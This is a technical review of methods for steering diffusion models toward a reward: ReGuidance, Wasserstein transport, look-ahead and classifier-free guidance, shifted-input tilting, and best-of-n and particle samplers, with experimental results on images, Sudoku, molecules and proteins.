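Karan and colleagues tested ReGuidance on 100 ImageNet images per task, starting from the reconstructions of three solvers, DPS, DAPS and DDRM. They measured agreement with the original image using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and realism using CMMD, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better for both. The table shows the scores before and after ReGuidance on the harder version of each task: filling in a box that hides more than half of the image, and enlarging an image by a factor of 16.

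| Initial solver | Large box, LPIPS | Large box, CMMD | 16× enlargement, LPIPS | 16× enlargement, CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 0.418 → 0.376 | 1.103 → 0.628 | 0.545 → 0.590 | 2.114 → 1.429 |
| DDRM | 0.426 → 0.372 | 1.164 → 0.616 | 0.511 → 0.530 | 1.549 → 1.971 |
| DPS | 0.393 → 0.386 | 0.720 → 1.107 | 0.523 → 0.493 | 0.576 → 0.705 |

Including the easier versions, ReGuidance improved 11 of 12 scores for filling in boxes but only 3 of 12 for enlargement. The initial noise partly explains the difference. When Karan and colleagues computed this noise from the original image, which a real user would not have, the scores for 16× enlargement improved to 0.222 and 0.407. They suspect that the weaker results come from poor initial reconstructions and numerical errors in the backward run. On the small images of CIFAR-10, ReGuidance improved seven of eight scores when starting from DAPS.

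As the theory predicts, the large-box scores starting from DAPS were worse with fresh noise in the second step (0.470 and 0.815) than with the deterministic sampler. But LPIPS compares each output with the original image, so it penalises a plausible alternative for the hidden region even if a correct posterior sampler would often return it. Neither score measures whether different reconstructions appear with the right probabilities.

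### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

The remaining option is to change the target. Moitra and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance and maximise

E_q[r] − κ W₂²(q, p),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem separates into one small problem for each base output. Since W₂²(q, p) is the smallest average of ‖x − y‖² over pairings of draws x from q with draws y from p, maximising over q is the same as maximising the average of r(x) − κ‖x − y‖² over all pairings in which y has distribution p. For each y, the best choice is to put all the probability on the point

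T(y) = the x that maximises r(x) − κ‖x − y‖².

No pairing can do better, because none can exceed this maximum at any y. To sample from the new target, one draws y from the base model as usual and returns T(y). The optimisation searches over a region chosen in advance, such as a ball or cube that contains the data.

Moitra and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally weighted Gaussian modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)² and κ = 0.15. The map then maximises −0.15[(x − 2)² + (x − y)²], so x is the midpoint between y and 2:

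T(y) = 1 + y/2.

This moves the left mode's centre from −2 to 0, leaves the right mode's centre at 2 and halves the spread of each mode. With the KL penalty and λ = 1, the tilt instead multiplies each mode's weight by its average exponentiated reward. The left mode's average is 0.123 times the right mode's, so the left mode's share falls to 0.123/1.123, or 0.11.

| Distribution | Weights (left, right) | Centres (left, right) | Standard deviation of each mode | Average reward |
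|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50, 0.50 | −2, 2 | 0.70 | −1.27 |
| KL target | 0.11, 0.89 | −1.49, 2 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| Transport target | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 2 | 0.35 | −0.32 |

The two targets have similar average rewards but very different outputs. Under the transport target, 48 per cent of outputs lie between −0.7 and 0.7, in the gap between the original modes, compared with 3 per cent under either the base distribution or the KL target.

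### Which rewards become easy and which stay hard

If the reward is concave, r(x) − κ‖x − y‖² is concave too, and standard convex optimisation finds its maximum over a convex region. This includes the reward −(d+5)(w·x)², which encodes PARTITION under the KL penalty. For this reward the map has a closed form, as long as the result stays inside the region:

T(y) = y − [(d+5)(w·y) / (κ + (d+5)‖w‖²)] w.

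With w = (1, 2, 3), κ = 1 and the base output (1, 1, 1), transport returns about (0.58, 0.15, −0.27). This point has a high reward because w·x is close to zero, but its entries aren't ±1, so it does not split the list. Transport avoids the hard problem because its outputs don't have to be possible under the base distribution.

Rewards that depend on only a few directions, r(x) = f(Ax), are also manageable, even if f is neither convex nor concave, as long as it changes at a bounded rate. The components of x that do not affect Ax should stay as close to y as possible, so the algorithm only searches a grid over the directions that do. It guarantees an objective within ε of the best possible value, but not closeness to the optimal distribution, since two distant points can score almost equally well. The grid can also be large. If the data radius, the norm of A, the rate of change of f and κ are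 all 1, then ε = 0.1 gives a bound of about 58,000 grid points for one direction and 3.3 billion for two.

Alignment remains hard for convex quadratic rewards in many directions. Moitra and colleagues prove this for a version that limits the Wasserstein distance instead of penalising it. In their construction, the base model always returns the origin, and the limit is loose enough to allow every distribution on the cube [−1, 1]^d. Alignment then means maximising the quadratic over the cube. The quadratic reaches its maximum at a corner, and for a suitable quadratic, the maximising corners are the solutions of MAX-CUT. But in the penalised version, a convex quadratic xᵀBx is easy if κ is larger than the largest eigenvalue of B, because the objective is then concave.

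| Reward | KL penalty | Squared-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy |
| Concave quadratic | Hard in the worst case, even in one direction | Easy |
| Convex, few directions | Exponential only in the number of directions | Exponential only in the number of directions |
| Convex quadratic, many directions | Hard in the worst case | Hard in the worst case for the constrained version |

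### What each target does to an output

The KL target only changes how often each output appears, while the transport target edits every output and keeps the proportions in which the base model produced the originals. For a linear reward r(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, transport adds v/(2κ) to every output, unless the boundary of the region prevents it. With an image reward that is linear in the pixels, transport would therefore add the same faint pattern to every picture. In the two-point example with v = 3 and κ = 1, the outputs −1 and +1 become 0.5 and 2.5, whereas the KL tilt with λ = 1 returns +1 with probability 0.998.

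Transport suits a user who wants to improve each output slightly while keeping the variety of the originals, as long as small moves in the chosen coordinates produce acceptable results. It also handles score errors better, because the network is used only for ordinary sampling and steering never takes it to unfamiliar inputs. If the reward is concave and the region is convex, the map never moves two points farther apart, so it cannot increase the base sampler's Wasserstein error. An optimisation error of at most α per output adds at most α to that error.

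For inverse problems, the transport target is usually wrong. Suppose a photograph has missing pixels and the reward is the likelihood of the visible ones. Transport takes an unrelated image from the base model, moves the pixels at the visible positions toward their measured values, and leaves the rest unchanged. The result can be half of one face joined to half of another. The KL target with λ = 1 is the posterior, which favors missing regions that fit the visible ones.

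## Experiments with trained networks

Most of the results so far assume exact scores, and many also assume a very simple base distribution. Neither assumption holds for trained networks. Experiments can test whether the common heuristics make the same errors in real image generators, and whether the shifted-input rule still works when a network replaces the score oracle. Nobody can compute the tilted distribution for large image models, so researchers either look for indirect signs of error or choose problems small enough to have a known answer.

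### Reward guidance on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested look-ahead guidance on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They used a Diamond Map to draw the look-ahead samples and generated four images per setting, with three rewards:

- blueness, the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels
- masked brightness, the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the average outside it
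- ImageReward, the learned model of human preferences.

With one look-ahead sample and a constant λ, guidance often raised the reward by dropping something the prompt asked for. It brightened the circle in a picture of a welder by removing the welder. The blueness reward erased an artist and some candles from one picture and washed the orange out of a fox's fur in another. With ImageReward, an archaeologist's brush disappeared. The damped schedule kept these details. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge that damping with one sample matched or beat using eight samples per step. It was also faster, taking 11 to 23 seconds per image instead of 37 to 76.

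The evidence for these three rewards is a few pictures for each of six prompts. The exact tilt might also drop some details at such large values of λ, so the pictures alone cannot show which method comes closer to it. Differences in the settings also make the comparison harder to interpret. The damped runs all used λ = 100, which the damping formula reduces while the noise level is high. The table compares the resulting starting value with the constant λ of the undamped run.

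| Picture | Reward | Constant λ | Damped λ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welder | Masked brightness | 100 | 33 |
| Artist | Blueness | 50 | 33 |
| Fox | Blueness | 100 | 33 |
| Archaeologist | ImageReward | 100 | 18 |
| Miner | ImageReward | 100 | 33 |
| Market | ImageReward | 50 | 67 |

For the market scene, the damped run had the larger λ at every noise level, so its better colours may come from stronger guidance. In the other five tests, the damped λ started lower and stayed near its starting value until little noise remained. Guidance acted in only five of the 28 sampling steps. If these were consecutive early steps, damping was nearly the same as using a smaller constant λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi included runs with a smaller constant, but for the artist this was 30, almost the same as the damped value.

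Blueness and masked brightness are also linear in the pixels. For a Gaussian base and a linear reward, look-ahead guidance has no bias and damping introduces one, so the Gaussian analysis cannot explain why damping helped with these rewards. FLUX.1's distribution isn't Gaussian, and the model generates a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels, so look-ahead guidance may be biased for other reasons. Dandapanthula and Boffi also rescale every guidance gradient to length one for numerical stability, a step the theory does not include.

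A fourth test gives quantitative results for a prompt describing a roadside diner with a neon sign that reads "ECLIPSE DINER". Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, is asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" is clearly readable. The reward is its log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no". The table gives the average probability of "yes" for single images and for the best of several, with a margin of two standard errors, from 20 images per method.

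| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | 0.781 ± 0.074 | 0.885 ± 0.021 | 0.904 ± 0.008 |
| One look-ahead sample | 0.626 ± 0.104 | 0.840 ± 0.054 | 0.901 ± 0.037 |
| Eight look-ahead samples | 0.776 ± 0.070 | 0.881 ± 0.022 | 0.910 ± 0.024 |
| One sample, damped | 0.826 ± 0.029 | 0.887 ± 0.022 | 0.914 ± 0.018 |

One-sample guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Damping reversed this drop, but its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error. When users choose the best of 16 samples, the four methods are indistinguishable, so nearly all the improvement here came from selection. This fits the theoretical finding that look-ahead guidance is poor at choosing between modes, although this reward is smooth, so the theorem about rewards with a jump does not cover it.

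### A checkerboard with a known answer

Dandapanthula and Boffi also trained a small four-layer network on points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width 1.5, and λ = 10. Rejection sampling gives exact samples from this tilted distribution, so the comparison has a correct answer. They measured the spread of 5,000 outputs per method by adding the variances along the two axes:

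- exact tilt: 0.457
- one look-ahead sample: 1.930
- eight look-ahead samples: 1.397.

For a single Gaussian mode, the calculations predict that guided outputs bunch too tightly. On the checkerboard, their spread is about four times too large. The bump is nearly flat far from its centre, so guidance barely moves samples in distant squares, whereas the exact tilt gives those squares almost no weight. The spread from samples left in distant squares therefore outweighs any bunching within each square. Using eight samples removes only about a third of the excess spread. Combining damping with best-of-n brought the outputs closer to the exact tilt.

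This test is better evidence for the theory than the FLUX.1 pictures because it compares whole distributions. It also shows that the two errors can shift a summary statistic in opposite directions, so a sampler can be wrong even when its spread looks right.

### Large guidance weights on digits and ImageNet

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, under classifier-free guidance, samples first move past a well-separated class and then return to its edge. The theorem requires an extremely large guidance weight w, so they looked for the same movement in trained models at ordinary weights.

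Their first test used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They treated one digit as the chosen class and the other nine as the second class, averaged 100 generated images from each class, and tracked the sampler's position along the line joining the two averages. For all ten digits, the average path overshot and turned back at large weights, as in the theorem. The best-looking images came at w = 3, the largest tested weight at which the path did not turn back. This sampler adds fresh noise, whereas the theorem covers only the deterministic sampler, so the overshoot seems to occur beyond the case the theorem covers.

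The turn did not appear on ImageNet. Chidambaram and colleagues guided the unconditional model of Dhariwal and Nichol with its classifier, using 25 deterministic steps. Even at w = 24, samples from the tiger class kept moving outward, which is closer to the result for overlapping Gaussians. They suspect that ImageNet classes are not separated well enough, and say that their theorem does not cover these images. They also describe the direction they measured along as very noisy, because it was computed from only 50 images from each side.

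They then measured how far pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255 before clipping, as a cruder sign that samples had left the data. For tigers, w = 4 was the largest weight they tried that gave no out-of-range error, and they judged its images the best. For killer whales and porcupines, there was already some error at w = 4. For basketballs, the error did not rise steadily with w, and the images looked poor at every weight.

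The evidence here is five classes judged by eye. Pixel range is also a weak test, because an image can have valid pixel values and still look nothing like a photograph. The experiments support the claim that large guidance weights distort images, but they don't show that the swing past the data causes the distortion on ImageNet.

### Which images classifier-free guidance favours

Pfrommer and colleagues model guidance by treating the unconditional distribution as a single coarse Gaussian. Their model predicts that guidance exaggerates the features that set each mode apart and draws samples toward the output that zero initial noise produces. They tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, and two ImageNet models they trained. The main measurements cover only four prompts and four classes, with 10,000 images for each prompt or class at each guidance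 weight up to w = 11 and the same initial noise reused at every weight.

One experiment tested the first prediction by grouping the conditional images into clusters and measuring how each cluster moved as w increased. Each cluster moved along the line from the average unconditional image to the cluster's own average at w = 11, with no net movement in random perpendicular directions. But the cluster's final position defines this line, so any consistent drift would look similar. The experiment also did not test the model's more specific prediction that the distance grows in proportion to 1 + w. A second, less circular measurement showed that at large w, each cluster's distribution became lopsided in the way that an inward pull toward the zero-noise output would produce.

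The pull itself was harder to test because the networks often produce broken images from an input of all zeros, which does not occur in training. Pfrommer and colleagues instead removed the lower 75 per cent of spatial frequencies along each axis of the initial noise. This removes the coarse structure that determines an image's layout but keeps fine noise like that in the training inputs.

They then looked for prompts on which FLUX.2 Klein divides its images between two modes, such as an animal facing left or right. They kept the 29 of 54 candidate prompts that had clear labels and a reasonably common second mode. A vision-language model labelled 512 images per prompt at each weight. When eight outputs from the filtered noise all showed the same mode, the theory predicted that this mode would become more common as w increased.

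In the five featured prompts, the predicted mode gained share, and the other mode survived even at w = 11. However, these prompts were chosen because they had the largest increases among the nearly even prompts, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs. An appendix plots every prompt for which the prediction was clear.

The second mode's survival at w = 11 could also be consistent with a slow but complete collapse, although Pfrommer and colleagues take it as evidence that the collapse is bounded. Under the earlier formula for two well-separated modes on a line, a mode that starts with 55 per cent of the images would have only 67 per cent at w = 11, but its share would still approach 100 per cent at much larger weights.

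### Queries outside the training data

The shifted-input rule avoids all of these approximations, but it gives the network inputs that are unusual in its training data, which consists only of base samples with added noise. To sample the linear tilt with vector v, the sampler evaluates the base denoiser at x + σ²v/a instead of x, where a = √(1−σ²).

The distance between the two kinds of input is easy to calculate for a standard Gaussian base. The training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 at every noise level. The tilted distribution has mean v, so the noisy points during tilted sampling have mean av. After the shift, their mean is

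av + σ²v/a = v/a,

because a² + σ² = 1. Their variance is still 1. With v = 3, the shifted inputs centre on 3.3 when a = 0.9 and on 6 when a = 0.5.

Some of this distance is unavoidable, because the tilted outputs lie near 3 and any correct method must evaluate the network there near the end of sampling. But at a = 0.5, a method that doesn't shift the input would evaluate the network around 1.5, where training data are common, while the shift moves the input to about 6.

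A denoiser can have a small average error in training and still have a large error at these inputs. Suppose that at a = 0.5 the learned denoiser is exact for inputs below 4 and wrong by 1 for inputs above 4. About 3 in 100,000 training inputs exceed 4, so the mean squared error in training is 0.00003. Correcting this mistake would barely reduce the training error. But about 98 per cent of the shifted inputs exceed 4, so the mean squared error in tilted sampling is 0.98. Inputs near 6 are about 66 million times as common in tilted sampling as in training, so mistakes there that add very little to the training error can add a lot to the sampling error.

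Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to tilted sampling with a trained network, because training the base model controls the network's error only along the path of the base distribution.

### Training on rescaled data

McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, change the training so that it covers the inputs the rule needs. Their method applies to data whose coordinates are all −1 or +1. They consider a reward that is also −1 or +1, such as whether a puzzle solution is valid, and append it to each data point as an extra coordinate. The tilt by exp(λ r(x)) then becomes a linear tilt along that coordinate, so the shifted-input rule applies. The tilt multiplies the odds of a reward of +1 by e^(2λ). If 5 per cent of the base model's outputs have a reward of +1, about 95 per cent of the tilted outputs should have it at λ = 3.

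During tilted sampling, the shift makes the reward coordinate far larger than the others. In ordinary training inputs, all coordinates have similar sizes. McDonald and Bartlett close this gap using the fact that every clean point x has the same length. Given a noisy point u, the probability of x is proportional to

p(x) exp((a/σ²)⟨u, x⟩),

because the term with ‖x‖² is constant. The denoiser therefore depends only on the vector (a/σ²)u. The sampler can shorten an input that is too long and compensate by changing the noise level that it reports to the network.

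Shortening does not change the input's direction, so the training data must also change. Before adding noise, the trainer multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, enlarging the reward coordinate and shrinking the others. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the probability of x given the noisy result u is proportional to

p(x) exp((a/σ²)⟨Du, x⟩).

This works because ‖Dx‖² is also the same for every x with ±1 entries. Noisy rescaled data are therefore equivalent to ordinary inputs at the point Du, and the correct answer is still the original x. The trainer can thus produce inputs with a dominant reward coordinate without sampling the tilted distribution. McDonald and Bartlett use ordinary noise in 3 of every 16 training draws. In the rest, they vary the factors at random and sometimes set many of them to zero, which teaches the network to fill in missing entries.

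After training, the same network works for every λ. But the reward has to be known before training, so the method cannot steer an existing model toward a new reward. It also moves some of the difficulty into training, because the extended data contain the answer to the reward question, and computing their exact denoiser can be as hard as the original sampling problem.

### Ising, Sudoku and digit results

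McDonald and Bartlett first used an Ising model with 12 spins and a reward for having exactly ten positive spins. The model has only 4,096 states, so they could compute the exact denoiser. The network matched it closely across the values of λ they tested, and the correct fraction of its outputs had exactly ten positive spins.

Sudoku is a harder test because a single wrong cell makes a grid invalid. A valid grid contains each digit once in every row, column and block. In each training set, 5 per cent of the grids were valid.

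| Grid | Valid grids | Training grids | Share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 288 | 150,000 | Correct up to 98 per cent, at λ ≈ 3.5 |
| 6 × 6 | 28 million | 5 million | Correct across the tested λ |
| 9 × 9 | Too many to list | 10 million | 87 per cent at λ = 3, instead of 95 |

A sampler can produce the correct share of valid grids and still return some solutions too often. On 4 × 4 grids, the tilted distribution assigns equal probability to all 288 solutions. McDonald and Bartlett collected 3,000 valid outputs from the sampler with the exact denoiser and another 3,000 with the network. With the exact denoiser, every solution appeared between 4 and 21 times, and the counts were consistent with uniformity (p = 0.60). With the network, one solution never appeared, another appeared 25 times, and the counts differed significantly from uniformity (p < 0.0001). Since only the denoiser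 differed, the network's errors caused the imbalance.

The network did not simply copy its training data. On 6 × 6 grids, 10 of 1,000 valid outputs matched a training grid, which is within the range of 3 to 14 matches that uniform sampling would produce. On 9 × 9 grids, none of 1,000 outputs matched one.

The 9 × 9 results depend heavily on which version of self-conditioning is used. In self-conditioning, the network receives one of its own earlier predictions as an extra input. One version runs the network twice at each step to make a new prediction for this purpose. The share of valid grids then levelled off near 60 per cent, although the generated reward coordinate indicated success at about the correct rate, which was much higher. Most of the failed grids were close to valid, and 90 per cent of all outputs differed from a valid grid in at most 10 of 324 bits. The other version reuses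 the prediction from the previous step, and about 90 per cent of its grids were valid.

The same network can complete partly filled grids if the sampler adds a linear tilt toward the given digits. With 71 of the 81 cells given, all 2,000 outputs were valid and kept the given digits. With 11 cells given, 80 per cent met both conditions.

On MNIST, McDonald and Bartlett replaced the single reward coordinate with ten coordinates that encode the digit. The version of self-conditioning that runs the network twice did better here, producing the requested digit at the correct rate up to λ ≈ 1. The version that had done better on Sudoku produced the requested digit too often, at a rate of 57.8 per cent instead of 45.9 when λ = 0.51. The two versions would perform equally well with exact scores, and the theory does not indicate which one to use for a new problem.

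These experiments show that a network can learn to answer the shifted queries. They are all small, and each output takes 1,000 sampling steps. They measure success against known correct rates, a stricter standard than most image experiments use.

### Tilting image embeddings

Karczewski and colleagues apply the rule to larger images by tilting an image's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. They train a model to denoise 256 × 256 ImageNet images and their embeddings together. The reward is the LAION aesthetic score, a linear function of the embedding trained to predict how attractive people find an image. To keep the shifted inputs bounded, they add the small quadratic term described earlier.

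Karczewski and colleagues compared the tilt with best-of-16, DPS and Feynman–Kac steering on the same joint model. Feynman–Kac steering is a particle method that selects partial generations by their estimated final reward. They measured realism by precision, the share of generated images that resemble a real image of the same class. They judged resemblance using DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network. Each average comes from 1,536 outputs.

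| Method | GPU time per output, tilt = 1 | Precision at the same LAION score |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1 | Reference |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | About the same, at λ = 3.5 |
| DPS | 12 | Similar |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 15 to 17 | Higher |

A high LAION score could come from exploiting quirks of the scoring model, so Karczewski and colleagues also used MUSIQ and NIMA, two aesthetic predictors that do not rely on CLIP. At the same LAION score, the tilt scored higher on both than any other method. Stronger tilts raised all three aesthetic scores but made the images less realistic. Feynman–Kac steering kept images more realistic, especially when it estimated the final reward from the denoised embedding. This method evaluates the network only at ordinary inputs, which may explain part of its advantage.

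The GPU-time comparison excludes training. Best-of-16 and DPS work with existing image models, while the tilt needs a model that also generates embeddings. Adding the embedding increased training compute by less than 1 per cent and hardly affected image quality. The joint model had an FID of 2.32, compared with 2.2 for REG, the model it extends.

Kandinsky 2.2, an existing image generator, already has the two-stage design described earlier, so Karczewski and colleagues could apply the rule without retraining it. In one chosen example, tilting toward the embedding of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* gave a lighthouse scene the painting's style while keeping the lighthouse. In their measurements, however, simple interpolation between the two embeddings gave a better trade-off than tilting between matching the style and matching the prompt. The tilted images also changed abruptly as the strength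 increased, so the strength was hard to tune.

### How close the networks come to the exact tilt

Karczewski and colleagues also estimated the exact tilt of their ImageNet model, since similar rewards and realism do not prove that a sampler has reached its target. They generated untilted images and weighted each in proportion to its exponentiated reward. The rule matched the weighted averages of both the LAION score and precision up to λ = 3.5. This is good evidence that the rule works for moderate tilts, although the full distributions could still differ. They could not estimate the target for stronger tilts.

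Their experiment with molecules measures the distance more directly because it uses MolGPT, a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters and so assigns each one an exact probability. Karczewski and colleagues trained it to generate molecules from noisy embeddings, which approximates the same kind of tilt without a diffusion model. A single network could then raise or lower six chemical properties, separately or together. For a given change in a property, it departed less from the base distribution than models trained specifically to control that property. It was still far from its target, though, with a KL divergence from the intended tilt about half that of the untilted model.

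The ImageNet model also failed a simple consistency check. Because the embeddings have a fixed length, the size of the quadratic term should not affect the output, but with the learned network it did, and Karczewski and colleagues had to tune that size. When no exact answer is available, running a sampler with two settings that should be equivalent is an easy way to detect network errors, although agreement between them would not prove that the output is correct.

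The errors the theory derives for heuristics do not depend on exact scores, and several appear in trained models. Look-ahead guidance fails to choose between modes on the checkerboard, and classifier-free guidance overshoots on MNIST. The evidence is weaker for large image generators, where nobody has separated the guidance formula's error from the network's.

The shifted-input rule depends far more on exact scores. The most accurate results with trained networks came from models whose training covered the shifted inputs, and even these models lost accuracy on strong tilts or large puzzles. So although the rule is an exact formula, there is still no guarantee that an arbitrary pre-trained generator will evaluate it accurately.

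## Best-of-n and particle methods for diffusion models

Another family of methods generates many outputs, or many partial outputs, and selects among them by reward. Selection needs no gradient, so it works with yes-or-no tests and non-differentiable scoring programs. With enough computation, it can also correct the errors of a guided sampler.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the tilted distribution p_λ by accepting each draw x from the base distribution p with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The average number of draws per accepted sample is the largest value of the ratio p_λ(x)/p(x). *SMCEvolve* (2026) bounds this ratio by exp(λΔ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The KL divergence of p_λ from p is the average logarithm of the same ratio under p_λ, so rejection sampling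 needs at least e^KL draws on average.

Suppose a user wants molecules that pass a certain test, and a sample from p passes with probability 1/1000. The ratio of the target distribution to p is then 1,000 for every passing molecule, the KL divergence is log 1000 ≈ 6.9, and rejection sampling takes 1,000 draws on average. Requiring the molecules to pass a second, independent test with probability 1/10 adds only 2.3 to the divergence but multiplies the average number of draws by ten.

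Best-of-n stops after n draws and keeps the best. In this example, best-of-16 finds the event with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 2,995 draws. If no two outputs have the same reward, the output of best-of-n has density

n F(x)^(n−1) p(x),

where F(x) is the share of base outputs with a lower reward than x. Best-of-n therefore never makes an output more than n times as likely as it was under p. Its KL divergence from p is log n − 1 + 1/n, which is only 1.8 at n = 16, and n must be about 2,700 for the divergence to reach 6.9.

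Importance sampling also draws n outputs, but it returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)), so the selection depends on λ. As n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution. However, Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* that the number of draws needed for an accurate result is again exponential in the KL divergence. At fixed n, importance sampling approaches best-of-n as λ increases.

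### Advancing, weighting and resampling

These methods complete every generation, even one that was heading for a poor result halfway through. A particle method moves this computation to the more promising candidates. It runs K partial generations, called particles, side by side. In the twisted diffusion sampler of Wu and colleagues, DPS steers each particle. Write p(x′ | x) for the base sampler's density of the next point and g(x′ | x) for the guided sampler's density. Let ĥ(x) be exp(λr) evaluated at the denoiser's output, which is the DPS approximation to h. Every particle starts with weight ĥ(x), and each step then has three parts:

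1. Advance: draw the next point x′ of each particle from g(x′ | x).
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by [p(x′ | x)/g(x′ | x)] × [ĥ(x′)/ĥ(x)].
3. Resample: draw K particles with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and reset the weights to be equal. This copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

Multiplying all the factors along one path shows why this corrects the guidance. The ratios p/g replace the guided sampler's density with the base sampler's. Every intermediate ĥ cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Only the final ĥ remains, and it equals exp(λ r(x)) because the denoiser returns a clean output unchanged. The weighted paths therefore target the tilted distribution, however poor the DPS approximation is at intermediate steps.

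Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as K grows, under regularity conditions that do not require ĥ to be accurate, but a better ĥ reduces the number of particles needed. With the exact h and exact guided steps, all the weights would be equal and one particle would be enough. With K = 1 and an approximate ĥ, resampling has no effect and the method is ordinary guidance.

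In the earlier example of two equally likely modes, with rewards 0 and 2 and λ = 1, the better mode should have probability 0.88. Suppose a biased guided sampler ends there 98 per cent of the time. Each output gets a weight of 0.5e²/0.98, about 3.8, if it is in the better mode and 0.5/0.02 = 25 if it is in the worse one. Reweighting then gives the better mode the correct share, 3.7/(3.7 + 0.5) = 0.88. But with four particles, 92 per cent of runs contain no output from the worse mode, and reweighting cannot add one. The better mode therefore gets 95 per cent of the weight on average, compared with about 89 per cent with 100 particles.

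### The twisted sampler

Wu and colleagues first tested the sampler on two-dimensional Gaussians with exact scores and known answers. The squared error in the estimated mean fell like 1/K, while the error from plain gradient guidance stayed large however many samples they drew.

On MNIST, most samples guided toward the class "7" did not look like a 7. With 64 particles, the classifier used for guidance assigned nearly all samples to the requested class. An importance sampler with the same guided steps but no resampling did about as well, so on this task the improvement came from the weights rather than from copying particles midway.

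They also designed proteins around a motif, a small functional fragment that the rest of the structure must hold in place. With eight particles and a model not trained for this task, the twisted sampler had a higher success rate than RFdiffusion, which was trained for it, on 11 of 24 benchmark problems and a lower one on another 11. The twisted sampler did better mostly on structures shorter than 100 residues. In these runs they doubled the logarithm of ĥ, and this heuristic raised the success rate in their test case.

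### Feynman–Kac steering

The twisted sampler needs a backward pass through the denoiser for every particle. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) usually avoid this by advancing the particles with the base model and using only reward values. They allow any intermediate weights whose product along a path equals exp(λ r(x)). In their image experiments, a particle's weight depends on the highest estimated reward it has reached so far, and they resample at only five of 100 steps.

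The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. GenEval checks whether an image shows what the prompt asks for. Methods with four samples are scored on the image with the highest reward.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.187 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | not reported |
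| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.55 | 8.1 |
| The same with gradients | 1.290 | 0.56 | 55 |

Best-of-4 alone achieves about four fifths of the improvement in ImageReward, and a similar share for the three other Stable Diffusion models tested. These scores also do not show that the outputs follow the tilted distribution. With λ = 10 and rewards between −2 and 2, the bound on the density ratio is e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, and four particles cannot be expected to represent this target.

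Resampling helps much more when good outputs are rare but noisy versions of them are recognisable. Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic language to find dangerous behaviour before deployment. Only 0.3 per cent of the base model's outputs were toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 3.7 per cent, and eight particles to 53.4 per cent. The last figure was 48.3 per cent when measured with a classifier that had not been used for steering.

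The quality of the intermediate estimate also matters. In an experiment that used four particles to guide an ImageNet model toward one of 1,000 classes, the average probability of the requested class was 0.59 with the twisted sampler's weights. The average rose to 0.88 when a classifier trained on noisy images replaced the reward evaluated at the denoiser's output, both in the guidance and in the weights.

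### Weights from the path

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models*, compute the weight from the random noise drawn at each step. Suppose guidance shifts the next point by a vector c and the sampler then adds τZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. Their method, URGE, multiplies the particle's weight by

exp(change in intermediate reward − ⟨c, Z⟩/τ − ‖c‖²/(2τ²)).

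For Gaussian steps of equal variance, the last two terms are the logarithm of p(x′ | x)/g(x′ | x), so this is the twisted sampler's correction in another form. Two earlier methods, FK Corrector and AFDPS, use weights that contain the score and second derivatives of the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the steps shrink, URGE's weights agree with these on average. Only the weights are "derivative-free", since a guided step still needs a gradient to compute c.

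In a test on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 30 dimensions, with exact scores and a quadratic reward, the sliced Wasserstein distance (an average of distances along one-dimensional projections) was 1.68 for guidance alone, 1.04 for AFDPS and 0.62 for URGE. Weighting guided particles only by the change in reward, without the correction for guidance, gave 0.85.

The evidence from images is weaker. On four reconstruction tasks, URGE performed about as well as the stochastic version of AFDPS. On text prompts with four particles, URGE had an average ImageReward of 0.996 and Feynman–Kac steering had 0.840. However, Wang and colleagues say that the base model generates the proposals in this test. If so, c is zero and URGE's weight is just the change in reward, so the advantage would have to come from other settings, such as how often the particles are resampled. Wang and colleagues' ten-seed baseline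 scores 0.214, far below the 0.737 that Singhal and colleagues report for best-of-4. They may have picked the best single seed for all prompts instead of the best image for each prompt.

### When one particle takes all the weight

Exponential weights easily become very uneven. Suppose λ = 10 and one of four particles has an estimated reward 0.5 above that of the other three, which are equal. Its weight is then e⁵ ≈ 148 times each of theirs, or 98 per cent of the total, and there is a 92 per cent chance that all four resampled particles are copies of it. A common measure of this collapse is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 4 for four equal weights and 1.04 here. Fresh noise later separates the copies, but they still share any features that were fixed before resampling, such as an image's layout.

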